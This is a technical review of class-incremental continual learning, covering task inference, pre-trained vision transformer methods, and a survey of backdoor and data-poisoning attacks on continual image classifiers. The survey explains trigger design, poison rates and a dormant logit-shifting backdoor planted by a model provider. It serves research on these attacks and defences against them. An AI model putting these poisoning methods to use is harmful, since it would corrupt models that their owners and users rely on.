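On Split MNIST, a network can tell 0 from 1 and 6 from 7 by whether the digit has a closed loop, but this feature does not separate 1 from 7. Those two digits never appear in the same task, so training without replay does not reward learning a feature that separates them. A separated softmax has the same weakness because, although it protects the old logits, it removes the only part of the loss that compares old classes with new ones.

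Methods that hardly forget anything can still score far lower in Class-IL than in Task-IL, so some of what looks like forgetting in Class-IL is knowledge that the network never acquired. HAT, a parameter isolation method, uses masks to protect the parts of the network that matter for each earlier task. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it scored 84.0% in Task-IL but only 41.1% in Class-IL, where Kim and colleagues chose the class with the highest output across all the tasks' heads. When they split the same 100 classes into twenty tasks, HAT's Task-IL score rose slightly to 85.0%, because each task had fewer classes to choose among, but its Class-IL score fell to 25.6%.

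### Inferring the task

Kim and colleagues expressed the difficulty as a product of two probabilities. Let $\mathbf{X}_k$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $k$, and $\mathbf{X}_{k,j}$ the inputs that belong to class $j$ of that task. If no input belongs to more than one class or task, then

$$P(x \in \mathbf{X}_{k,j}) = P(x \in \mathbf{X}_{k,j} \mid x \in \mathbf{X}_k) \times P(x \in \mathbf{X}_k)$$

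The first factor is the probability of the class within its task, which is all that Task-IL requires. The second is the probability of the task. After the second task, the network gives the picture of a 0 an 88% probability of being a 0 if it belongs to the first pair, but only a 27% probability of belonging to that pair. The product is the 24% in the table. The loss is the sum of the two parts. The choice within the pair contributes 0.13 and the choice of task contributes 1.31, so weak task inference accounts for over 90% of the total.

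The same decomposition explains why a backdoor can target more labels in Class-IL than in Task-IL. In Class-IL, a trigger can make the model assign an image a label from another task by changing the inferred task as well as the class. In Task-IL, the model chooses only among the classes of the task it is given, so a trigger cannot produce a label from another task.

If a network classifies an image correctly among all classes, it must also classify it correctly among the classes of the image's own task. Class-IL accuracy divided by Task-IL accuracy is therefore the share of correct Task-IL answers that remain correct when the network isn't told the task. The table gives this share for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. SupSup, another parameter isolation method, finds a separate part of the network for each task.

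| Method | Task-IL | Class-IL | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49% |
| SupSup | 87.9 | 44.6 | 51% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0 | 63.3 | 69% |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0 | 65.1 | 70% |

CSI is a method for out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. During training, it uses rotated copies of the images as out-of-distribution examples, so each task's part of the network learns to reject unfamiliar images without seeing any from other tasks.

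CSI also improved the Task-IL scores, so only part of the Class-IL gain comes from better task inference. That part is still most of the gain, because if the Class-IL score had stayed at 49% of the Task-IL score, HAT with CSI would have scored about 45% in Class-IL instead of 63.3%.

Kim and colleagues also proved a general link between the two problems. Suppose each task has a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to it, and let $\delta_k$ be the most that the detector for task $k$ loses on the input, measured by cross-entropy. Dividing each detector's probability by the sum over all detectors gives a task prediction. For an input from task $k_0$, the loss of this prediction is at most

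$$e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

If every detector gives the right verdict a probability of 95%, the correct task is guaranteed a probability of at least 77% with five tasks, but only 35% with twenty, because each additional detector can wrongly assign a small share of the probability to its own task. These are worst cases, but they show why longer sequences need better detectors.

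Conversely, a model that infers the task well already contains a good out-of-distribution detector for each task. Good classification within tasks and good detection are therefore both necessary for good Class-IL performance, and together they are sufficient. The proofs apply to trained models and do not show how to train one. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) later proved that Class-IL is learnable under two assumptions, one of which is that out-of-distribution detection is learnable. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extended the theory to inputs that belong to none of the tasks learned so far.

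An ordinary detector has to reject anything unfamiliar, but a Class-IL learner has some information about the other tasks, for example from replayed images. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that the learner should use this information. Their method compares how likely an input is under one task with how likely it is under the alternatives.

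Heads trained on separate tasks may also produce logits on different scales, so a 5 from one may indicate no more confidence than a 3 from another. Kim and colleagues corrected this by scaling and shifting each task's outputs, using a small memory of old images. This raised HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2% with ten tasks and from 54.6% to 58.0% with twenty, so differences in scale explain only a small part of the gap. *DRL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same mismatch during training, by teaching the network to keep the correct class's logit above a fixed value, and all other logits below it, with the same value used at every stage.

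### Accuracy with pre-trained models, 2025 and 2026

The networks in the experiments above mostly learned from scratch. Recent work usually starts with a vision transformer already trained on a large image collection. This type of network cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Pre-training alone does not prevent forgetting. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* that plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks ends at 29.21% accuracy, against 91.38% for joint training. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also describe the forgetting from direct fine-tuning as severe in *MILES*.

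Most methods therefore freeze the pre-trained network and train small additions to it. Prompts are learned vectors that the network processes along with the image patches, and adapters are layers inserted between the frozen ones. Earlier prompt methods chose or combined fixed vectors to suit each image, but Park and colleagues found that the resulting prompts became very similar. Their method learns a distribution for each prompt, draws varied prompts from a mixture of these distributions, and penalizes abrupt changes in them.

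In *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept adjusting the network's features through small trainable additions. Their method, SLDC, records the average and spread of each class's features. Training on a new task shifts the features, which makes the old records inaccurate. To correct them, SLDC runs the new task's images through the network from before and after this training, fits a mapping from the earlier features to the later ones, and applies it to the old classes' records. It then draws artificial features for every class from the updated records and retrains the output layer on all classes together, without any stored images.

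The table compares both methods with joint training after ten tasks. CUB-200 contains 200 species of bird, Cars-196 contains 196 types of car, and ImageNet-R contains sketches, cartoons and other unusual pictures of 200 kinds of object. Rao and colleagues' figures are for SLDC with distillation and some additional unlabelled images.

| Study | Benchmark | Class-IL | Joint training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
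| Park and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 89.38 | 91.38 | 2.00 |
| Park and colleagues | CUB-200 | 87.52 | 88.41 | 0.89 |
| Park and colleagues | ImageNet-R | 80.23 | 82.06 | 1.83 |
| Rao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 91.48 | 93.56 | 2.08 |
| Rao and colleagues | CUB-200 | 87.15 | 88.43 | 1.28 |
| Rao and colleagues | Cars-196 | 80.50 | 83.79 | 3.29 |
| Rao and colleagues | ImageNet-R | 80.00 | 82.74 | 2.74 |

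A gap of one to three points is small compared with the 12 points between replay and joint training on CIFAR-100 in van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 experiments. SLDC was not the best method on every benchmark. CoFiMA, which averages the weights of the current and earlier models, reached 92.77% on CIFAR-100 in Rao and colleagues' tests, 0.79 points below joint training.

The gap grows with the number of tasks. On ImageNet-R, Park and colleagues' method fell 1.53 points short of joint training with five tasks and 3.05 points short with twenty. *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) found that all the methods it tested did significantly worse with 50 steps than with ten.

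Frozen features help because they already separate many classes the learner has not yet seen. Analytic learning takes this furthest by fitting the output layer with least squares, which needs only running totals over the images. As long as the features stay fixed, adding a new task's totals gives the same output layer as fitting all tasks at once, so the layer forgets nothing. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frozen vision transformer with such an output layer scored 84.61% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and 84.64% in twenty.

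However, fixed features may suit later classes poorly. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the network to the first task before freezing it. With adapters, accuracy was 90.80% when the classes were split into ten tasks and 89.39% with twenty. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a compact set of changes to the weights, accuracy was 90.62% with ten tasks but only 3.36% with twenty. They suggest that the smaller first task in the twenty-task split left the network with features too narrow for later classes.

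Their own method, VILA, adds a second frozen network, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. VILA scored 85.28% on ImageNet-R in twenty tasks. That is higher than the joint training scores in the table, but those networks did not use CLIP, so the comparison doesn't show that learning in sequence beats learning jointly. Accuracy also varies widely by subject, with VILA scoring 98.71% on human actions but 65.56% on types of aircraft, both in twenty tasks. Without a joint training score for aircraft, it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from learning in sequence.

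### Where "hardest" needs qualifying

Class-IL does not always give the lowest accuracy of the three settings. In van de Ven and colleagues' experiments on Split CIFAR-100, joint training did worse in Domain-IL than in Class-IL, because the Domain-IL version groups unrelated objects under the same label. Class-IL was the hardest there because replay fell so far below joint training. Hsu and colleagues also showed, with a sequence of 78 tasks, that Task-IL can be difficult. The claim that Class-IL is hardest holds best when the three settings are compared on the same data, with the same network, relative to joint training.

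Other conditions can make learning even harder, and most of them apply on top of Class-IL. In online learning, for example, the network sees each new image only once. The table shows the final accuracy Zhao and colleagues measured on CUB-200, split into twenty tasks, with their usual training and with a single pass through the data.

| Method | Type | Usual training | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
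| CODA-Prompt | Prompts | 68.45 | 30.66 |
| L2P | Prompts | 64.21 | 50.13 |
| CL-LoRA | Low-rank adaptation | 73.92 | 80.66 |
| RanPAC | Analytic | 88.93 | 88.92 |
| VILA | Analytic | 89.36 | 89.37 |

With online learning, the two prompt methods lost 38 and 14 points, presumably because their prompts had too little training. The analytic methods lost nothing, since least squares needs only one pass. CL-LoRA improved, perhaps because fewer updates disturbed its earlier knowledge less.

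In few-shot Class-IL, the learner gets only a handful of images for each new class, and all classes still compete at test time. *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* (2026) found that vision transformers without pre-training had low accuracy in this setting because they need a lot of data.

Class-IL remained the hardest of the three settings in van de Ven and colleagues' stream of digits, where one task gradually gave way to the next. Methods that do something at the end of each task, such as EWC, need changes before they can run on such a stream. Kim and colleagues' decomposition still applies when a class appears in two tasks. If the first dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers, and the second contains dogs, computers and cars, the later dogs count as additional data for the first task.

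Forgetting can persist even when old classes return, as they often would in practice. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) tested this with learners that store no images. When the loss covered all classes, accuracy dropped sharply after each task, and the networks forgot a class more the longer it had been absent. Freezing the output weights of absent classes removed much of this bias. How often a class returned made only a minor difference. These results fit the slopes derived above, because an old class's score keeps falling in every task from which it is absent.

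Another objection is that ImageNet-R takes its classes from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which Park and colleagues' network had trained with labels. The network had therefore learned all 200 classes, though in a different style, before the first task began. The few-shot study acknowledges the same problem in its own results, where the model pre-trained on ImageNet had the best accuracy but "leaks information".

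Pre-training without labels gives some idea of how much this matters. When Park and colleagues used networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, accuracy on ImageNet-R in ten tasks fell from 80.23% to 72.71% with one kind of pre-training and to 69.41% with another. In tests by Rao and colleagues, pre-training without labels lowered the accuracy of joint training on ImageNet-R from 82.74% to 75.95%, but the gap between joint training and SLDC barely changed, from 2.74 points to 2.81. On Cars-196 the gap shrank from 3.29 points to 0.55.

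Labels from pre-training thus seem to raise accuracy in both kinds of training without explaining the small gap between the two. The images still overlap, since both networks had seen photographs of the same kinds of object. In a related check, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's image network with DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and reported that VILA remained robust. The change removes any class names that CLIP had learned from captions, but DINOv2 may also have seen the same kinds of object.

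## The first attacks across tasks, 2020 to 2022

From 2020 onwards, a few groups tested whether an attack during one task could harm a model's performance on inputs from another. Two lines of work found that it could. In one, the attacker poisons a later task and performance on an earlier one suffers. In the other, the attacker tampers with the original model, but the damage appears only after a user teaches it new classes.

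### False memories

Misleading information after an event can change how people remember it. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) borrowed the term "false memory" from psychology to describe a similar effect in neural networks.

Suppose a network learns upright digits first and tilted digits later. The attacker adds some tilted digits with a small pattern and the wrong label, 0, to the training data. The network learns to link the pattern with that label. It then classifies an upright 7 with the same pattern as 0, although the attacker never touched the upright training data. The upright digits are the target task, the task whose inputs the attacker wants the network to misclassify.

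Umer and colleagues tried this on EWC, using a network the same size as the one van de Ven and Tolias used for Split MNIST. They worked in Task-IL with five tasks from either Permuted MNIST or Split MNIST, and always targeted the first task. The trigger was a small grey square in the bottom right corner. They added it to 1% of the training images in the last four tasks, the last two, or only the last one.

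The tests added the trigger to up to half of the first task's images and measured accuracy on triggered and clean images together. After the longest attack on Permuted MNIST, accuracy was 97.97% without triggers and 68.64% with triggers on half the images, so the triggered half must have scored about 39%. The table gives accuracy on the first task in percent, with the figures for triggered images calculated in the same way.

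| Poisoned tasks | Permuted MNIST, clean | Permuted MNIST, triggered | Split MNIST, clean | Split MNIST, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 97.97 | 39 | 98.58 | 54 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.04 | 83 | 98.25 | 54 |
| 5 only | 98.05 | 85 | 96.36 | 54 |

The network still classified 96% to 98% of the clean images correctly, so it had not forgotten the first task in the usual sense. As with any backdoor, its accuracy fell only when the trigger was present.

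On Permuted MNIST, the attack was weak unless it continued over several tasks. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, the network still classified 85% of the triggered images correctly, so the attacker had far less than the complete control that Umer and colleagues claimed for an attack on a single task. The longest attack did much more damage, so the poison in the earlier tasks must have had some lasting effect on the weights.

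On Split MNIST, accuracy on triggered images was about 54% whichever tasks the attacker poisoned, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two digits. The shortest attack led to slightly lower accuracy on the mixture of clean and triggered images, apparently because accuracy on clean images was about two points lower, while accuracy on triggered images was no worse. Umer and colleagues thought this attack was slightly more harmful than the others, perhaps because a trigger works better when it is linked to fewer wrong labels.

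On Split MNIST, the attacker took the wrong labels from the later tasks. In the second task, for example, the attacker put the trigger on some 3s and labelled them 2. Umer and colleagues expected the network to give triggered 0s and 1s one of these later labels. That cannot happen in Task-IL, so the trigger can at most make the network confuse 0 and 1.

They also argued that EWC would protect the backdoor, because its penalty would keep later tasks from changing the weights that respond to the trigger. This is an early form of the claim that remedies for forgetting can preserve a backdoor. The experiments did not really test it, because all three attacks included the last task, so no clean task followed.

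### Replay learners and fainter triggers

Two further studies applied the attack to Domain-IL and Class-IL. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, tested EWC, two other regularisation methods and deep generative replay (with and without distillation).

They also made the trigger much fainter. It was a frame around the digit, with pixels raised from black to 3% of full brightness. People cannot see such a frame, but a network can detect it because it receives the pixel values directly.

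In this study the attacker poisoned every task except the first, which was the target. The poison again made up 1% of the training data, and the target label was 0. At test time, every image from the first task except the 0s carried the trigger. If the attack succeeds completely on a task with ten digits, the network gets only the 0s right and its accuracy is about 10%.

One benchmark was Rotated MNIST, in which each task contains the ten digits rotated by a different angle. In Domain-IL, accuracy on the first task fell from 87–88% to about 10–11% with the regularisation methods, and from 96–97% to 11–12% with replay. The regularisation results are good evidence of a cross-task backdoor, since the poisoned images came from other tasks. Domain-IL's shared outputs help the backdoor spread, because a link between the trigger and the output for 0 can work at any angle.

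In Class-IL, each angle has its own ten classes, for 50 in all. Umer and Polikar left out the regularisation methods because these failed in Class-IL even without an attack. The attack reduced accuracy on the first task from 73% to 9% with replay, and from 80% to 9% with replay and distillation.

In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) again targeted the first of five tasks, but this time poisoned only the last. In Class-IL on Rotated MNIST, accuracy on the first task still fell from 73% to 8% with replay, and from 80% to 10% with distillation.

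The table compares the two designs in Class-IL. It gives accuracy on the first task in percent, averaged over ten runs for the attacks.

| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Tasks 2 to 5 poisoned (2021) | Only task 5 poisoned (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Replay | 73 | 9 | 8 |
| Rotated MNIST | Replay with distillation | 80 | 9 | 10 |
| Split MNIST | Replay | 84 | 42 | 43 |
| Split MNIST | Replay with distillation | 95 | 43 | 44 |

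The attack was about as strong on Split MNIST as on Rotated MNIST, although the scores are very different. The first pair in Split MNIST contains only 0s and 1s. The 0s, which carried no trigger, make up almost half of the test, so a score just above 40% means the network got nearly all the triggered 1s wrong.

### What the attacker had to know

In both studies the attacker could add training data but had no access to the network's weights. The attacker also needed to place the trigger on inputs at test time. These capabilities were enough to attack regularisation methods, and the poisoned images could come from whatever task the network was learning.

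Replay learners were harder to attack because they keep training on generated images of the first task with the correct labels. Umer and Polikar describe this as a built-in defence against an attacker who does not know about the replay. An attacker who does know can take real images from the first task, add the trigger and the wrong label, and insert them into a later task's training data. The network then learns from the replayed images that a plain 7 is a 7, and from the poisoned ones that a 7 with a frame is a 0.

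The choice of poisoned images weakens the Class-IL results as evidence that a backdoor spreads across tasks. The poison arrived during a later task but consisted of images from the first, so the network learned the trigger on the same kind of image it was later tested on. In their 2022 study, Umer and Polikar call it trivial to plant a trigger in the target task's own training data and then use it on that task. Their Class-IL attack differs from this mainly in its timing. It shows that an attacker can corrupt an old task long after the network has learned it, but not that a trigger learned on new classes also works on old ones.

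The wrong label could also expose the attack. In a strict Class-IL sequence, the last task contains only new classes, but the poisoned images carry a label from the first task. A simple check for labels outside the current task would find them, unless the learner accepts more examples of old classes, as many practical systems would.

For Class-IL, neither study gives an attack success rate, so the size of the drop has to substitute for it. They also omit the accuracy on clean first-task images after the attack, which would show whether the owner could notice it. In Domain-IL, the 2022 study reports success rates of 98% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Umer and Polikar did not attack Class-IL on those images because generative replay failed there even without an attack.

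On Rotated MNIST in the 2022 study, the attack lowered replay's score from 95% to 11% in Domain-IL and from 73% to 8% in Class-IL. Both final scores are about as low as scores on this test can go, and the Class-IL drop is smaller only because the learner had already forgotten more. The results therefore do not show that Class-IL is more vulnerable than Domain-IL. A comparison of one attack in all three settings followed in 2023.

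Umer and Polikar considered an attack during the last task the hardest case because the network had learned the target task long before. But no later training can erase the backdoor before the test, which makes this case the easiest in another respect. Later work, such as Guo, Kumar and Tourani's *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2025), studied whether a backdoor lasts through further tasks.

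### Forgetting without a trigger

Two of these studies use "targeted forgetting" loosely in their titles, since the forgetting happens only when the trigger is present. By contrast, Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, made a network lose accuracy on ordinary images of an old task.

The obvious way to attack an old task is to add mislabelled images from it to the new task's data. These images do far more harm to a continual learner than to a network trained on all tasks together. In joint training, correctly labelled images from the old task far outnumber them, but a continual learner without replay may have no other old-task images while it trains on the new task.

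But mislabelled images are easy to spot, so Li and Ditzler looked for a less obvious poison with the same effect. They slightly altered images from the new task and kept the correct labels, choosing the changes so that training on these images would move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled old ones. An image of a shirt labelled "shirt" can then make the network worse at recognising digits.

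They tested this on three tasks in sequence: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. The first task was the target, and the attacker poisoned the other two. The table gives the accuracy on the digits in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column is for the obvious attack, in which the attacker added mislabelled digits, equal to 10% of the data, to the later tasks.

| Method | No poison | 5% altered images | 15% altered images | 10% mislabelled digits |
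|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 66.73 | 61.15 | 53.27 | 4.79 |
| Online EWC | 69.43 | 62.95 | 55.07 | 2.57 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 65.97 | 63.32 | 54.62 | 3.79 |

Li and Ditzler also tested 20%, but their published figures for EWC and online EWC at that level are identical in all three tasks, which is probably a copying error. At 15%, altered images lowered the network's accuracy on the digits by 11 to 14 points but changed its accuracy on the other two tasks by about two points or less.

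On Rotated MNIST, the damage depended more on the method. When 20% of the later data was altered images, accuracy on the first task fell from 59.02% to 44.78% with synaptic intelligence, but only from 73.20% to 67.12% with EWC. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC held up better because it keeps separate importance values for each old task. Its protection against forgetting seems to have weakened the attack, which aimed to make the network forget.

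The attack affects every image of the old task, so the attacker needs no access to the inputs at test time. However, the attacker needs to know much more. Li and Ditzler assumed full access to the network's weights, the new task's data and the old task's data, but did not allow the attacker to insert old images. The attack also has a weaker effect than a backdoor, even though it uses at least five times as much poison. An owner who still tests the network on the old task would see the drop in performance.

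These experiments did not cover Class-IL either. Li and Ditzler describe the sequence of digits, clothing and characters as task-incremental, but all three tasks shared one output layer and the network did not receive the task's identity. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) later extended the attack to generative replay. *Continual Poisoning of Generative Models to Promote Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kang and colleagues, 2022) also aimed to make replay learners forget earlier tasks while keeping accuracy on the current task high.

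### A dormant backdoor in a pre-trained model

Many developers download a trained model and add their own classes. In *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, published online in August 2022, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model's provider could hide a backdoor that works only after the user has added classes. The provider cannot build an ordinary backdoor with one of the new classes as its target label, because the provider does not know which classes the user will add and the original model has no output for them.

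Their solution is a trigger that lowers the logits of all the existing classes by the same amount. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the trigger lowers each logit by $d$, then

$$\frac{e^{z_i-d}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-d}} = \frac{e^{-d}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-d}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Once the user adds new classes, the sum in the denominator includes logits that the trigger does not lower, and the factor $e^{-d}$ no longer cancels.

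Suppose the original model knows the digits 0 and 1, and the user adds 2 and 3. The logits below are invented. The picture shows a 1, and the trigger lowers the logits for 0 and 1 by 6 each.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the trigger | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit with the trigger | −5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability among 0 and 1, with or without the trigger | 2% | 98% | | |
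| Probability among all four, without the trigger | 2% | 93% | 5% | 1% |
| Probability among all four, with the trigger | 0.1% | 4% | 84% | 11% |

Before the user adds any classes, the model gives the picture a 98% probability of being a 1, with or without the trigger. Afterwards, it still recognises a clean 1 but classifies a triggered 1 as a 2. This can happen even if the user's own data is clean.

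The same shift has no effect in Task-IL, where the model compares only the logits of 0 and 1 and the trigger has lowered both equally. It has no effect in Domain-IL either, because later tasks add no new outputs. An attacker can still plant other kinds of backdoor in those settings, but this one depends on the model comparing old classes with new ones.

In terms of Kim and colleagues' decomposition, the trigger attacks only task inference. The probability that the picture is a 1, given that it belongs to the first pair, stays at 98%. The probability that it belongs to the first pair at all falls from 95% to 4%. If $P$ is that second probability on a clean image, then the trigger changes it to

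$$\frac{P e^{-d}}{P e^{-d} + 1 - P}$$

so each extra point of $d$ divides the odds of the old classes by about 2.7. In the example, the logit for 1 leads the best new logit by 3, and any drop of more than 3 changes the answer. A learner that already favours recent classes has a smaller lead to overcome. A correction that lowers all the new logits, as BiC's can, would make the attacker's job harder by widening it.

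This attack works forward in time, since the tampering comes before the new classes. It differs from a false memory in reverse because the triggered images that the model gets wrong are mainly those of the old classes. For a triggered picture of a 2, the logit for 2 would stay the same while the logits for the competing old classes fell, so the model would become more confident that it is a 2.

Jiang and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The basic one retrains the original model so that the trigger lowers all its logits together. The other uses a single neuron in the layer before the outputs, which responds to the trigger and lowers the logits of all the old classes equally. When the user adds classes, their outputs get new weights, which do not carry over this effect.

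They tested three models on photographs. The first was trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the tenth. The second was trained on eight digits from photographs of house numbers and then on two more, and the third on 38 kinds of traffic sign and then on five more. They added the new classes with EEIL (end-to-end incremental learning), which combines distillation with replay of a limited number of stored images, here 2,000. The table gives the extended models' results in percent.

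| Images | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, basic version | Clean accuracy, one-neuron version | Success, basic version | Success, one-neuron version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.14 | 85.89 | 86.86 | 99.16 | 100 |
| House numbers | 91.59 | 91.43 | 91.24 | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 94.23 | 93.39 | 93.73 | 100 | 100 |

The backdoor changed clean accuracy by less than one point, so an ordinary test would not reveal it. EEIL ends with a round of training on equal numbers of images from each class, which is meant to reduce bias towards new classes, but the attack still worked.

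Jiang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model assigns a triggered image to any wrong class, which is a looser measure than counting only images assigned to a chosen target label. The specific trigger still matters, since the success rate was between 4% and 7% when they replaced it with a random pattern. On CIFAR-10, that is below the model's ordinary error rate of about 14%, so the published figures probably leave out some ordinary mistakes.

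They also tested the attack against a user who retrains the whole network on all the original training data plus the new images. The one-neuron version still succeeded on at least 95.76% of triggered images. The basic version fell to 79.83% on CIFAR-10 and 77.56% on house numbers, but remained at 99.95% on traffic signs.

The basic backdoor was thus weaker on two of the three datasets when the user had all the old data. Full retraining may have partly erased it, or EEIL, with so few old images, may have left some bias towards new classes that helped the trigger. The random patterns offer some support for the second explanation, because they also had more effect under EEIL than after full retraining, where they succeeded less than 2% of the time.

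The trigger had some effect on the original models even before the user added any classes. The traffic-sign model classified 82.28% of triggered signs correctly with the one-neuron version and 73.26% with the basic version, compared with 92.17% for a clean model shown the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the one-neuron version stayed within 1.2 points of the clean model.

The attacker here is far more powerful than in the studies of false memories. Jiang and colleagues assumed complete control over the original model's training and access to all its data, much as Gu and colleagues had in *BadNets*, whereas Umer and Polikar's attacker could only add a few images. But Jiang and colleagues' attacker has no influence over the user's later training and cannot choose which new class the triggered images will go to. This did not matter on CIFAR-10, where there was only one new class,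 but with several, the one-neuron version sends triggered images to whichever new class gets the largest weight from the altered neuron. Each model in these tests also grew only once, so they do not show how the trigger would behave after a user had added classes in several stages.

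## One attack tested in all three settings, 2023

Each attack from 2020 to 2022 targeted one task or one set of old classes. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether poisoning a single task would make a trigger work on every other task, including tasks the attacker had never seen. They tested eleven learners, using the same trigger in Task-IL, Domain-IL and Class-IL.

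One proposed use of continual learning is to train a shared model across institutions that cannot pool their data, such as hospitals. Each institution trains the model on its own records and passes it to the next. An attacker who poisons one institution's records may then affect all the others.

### The attacker and the learners

The attacker in this study sees only the current task's training data and can add poisoned images equal to at most 5% of it. It knows nothing about the network's weights and cannot interfere with training. By contrast, the attacker in Jiang and colleagues' work controlled the original model's training, and the attacker in Umer and Polikar's work needed real images from the target task to attack a replay learner.

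Most of the experiments used Permuted MNIST with ten tasks. Zhong and colleagues copied 5% of a task's 60,000 images, covered the upper left corner of each copy with a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard, and labelled the copies as the task's first class. They added the copies to the original images of either the first or the last task. After the tenth task, they measured accuracy on clean and triggered images from all ten tasks. They ran each experiment three times.

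The checkerboard must have been added after the pixels were scrambled, because otherwise it would have landed on different pixels in each task. It was therefore the only pattern that looked the same in every task, which may have helped the backdoor carry over. The false labels all belonged to the current task, so a check for labels from other tasks would not have found them, but the poisoned images did stand out in the network's internal activations.

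| Type of learner | Learners | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter isolation | Context-dependent gating (XdG) | Task-IL |
| Regularisation | EWC, online EWC, synaptic intelligence, LwF | Task-IL, Domain-IL |
| Replay of generated images | Deep generative replay, the same with distillation, replay through feedback | All three |
| Replay of stored images | Experience replay, A-GEM | All three |
| Replay and classification with exemplars | iCaRL | Class-IL |

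Replay through feedback builds the image generator into the classifier. Experience replay mixes stored images into the training data, while A-GEM uses them to block weight changes that would make the network worse at old tasks. Zhong and colleagues used van de Ven and Tolias's code with mostly the same settings, so we can use the 2019 results to estimate how well many of these learners perform without an attack.

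### Forward and backward spread

In Domain-IL and Class-IL, accuracy on triggered images from the poisoned task fell to nearly zero with every learner. The trigger also affected other tasks, later ones more than earlier ones. With deep generative replay, poisoning the first task reduced accuracy on triggered images from all nine later tasks to nearly zero, whereas poisoning the last task reduced accuracy on those from earlier tasks by only about 30%.

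In 2019 this learner scored 95.09% in Domain-IL and 92.19% in Class-IL. If it did about as well in the 2023 test before the attack, it still correctly classified between 62% and 67% of the triggered images from earlier tasks.

Zhong and colleagues explain the difference as a competition between the trigger and the digit. When the attacker poisons the last task, the network has already learned nine tasks from clean images, and replay helps it remember them. A triggered image from an old task then contains a familiar digit associated with the right answer and a new pattern associated with the wrong one, and the network often still classifies the image by its digit.

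When the attacker poisons the first task, the network has no earlier knowledge to compete with the trigger. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label, and a fixed checkerboard is easier to learn than the shapes of ten digits. The method that prevents forgetting then preserves the trigger's link to the wrong label along with the rest of the first task.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhong and colleagues did not test it separately. It also does not explain why an old trigger so easily overrides digits learned in later tasks, since the network learns those from clean images too. Replay may be part of the reason. On Split MNIST, the generator reproduced the trigger in its images, even in images of digits from a clean task, so replay may have kept training the network on the backdoor.

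The weight of the poison in training may matter as well. In van de Ven and Tolias's version of generative replay, the loss during task $K$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The 3,000 poisoned images make up 4.8% of the current task's 63,000 images. In the first task, where there is nothing to replay, they also have 4.8% of the weight in the loss. In the tenth task they have 0.48%, because the current task counts for a tenth of the total. If Zhong and colleagues kept this weighting, the poison had a tenth as much influence per training step in the last task as in the first. It still ruined accuracy on triggered images from the last task, but the backdoor may have been too weak to override what the model had learned well about digits from other tasks.

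Poisoning only a middle task would have been a better test of which direction the backdoor spreads, because the same amount of poisoned data could then have affected both earlier and later tasks in the same network.

The weaker backward spread may not protect institutions that pass a model around in a circle, because those that train it before the poisoned institution train it again afterwards in the next round.

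### Smaller amounts of poison

Zhong and colleagues repeated the Domain-IL and Class-IL experiments, lowering the poisoned share of a task from 5% to 2.5%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1%. Accuracy still fell sharply for most learners when the share was above 1%, and it dropped noticeably for every learner even at 0.1%. On Permuted MNIST, 0.1% of a task is 60 images.

The only figure given for this dose is for EWC in Domain-IL. With 0.1% of the first task poisoned, EWC's average accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks was 14.48%, about 80 points lower than without an attack. EWC retains its knowledge well in this setting, and it apparently retained the backdoor too.

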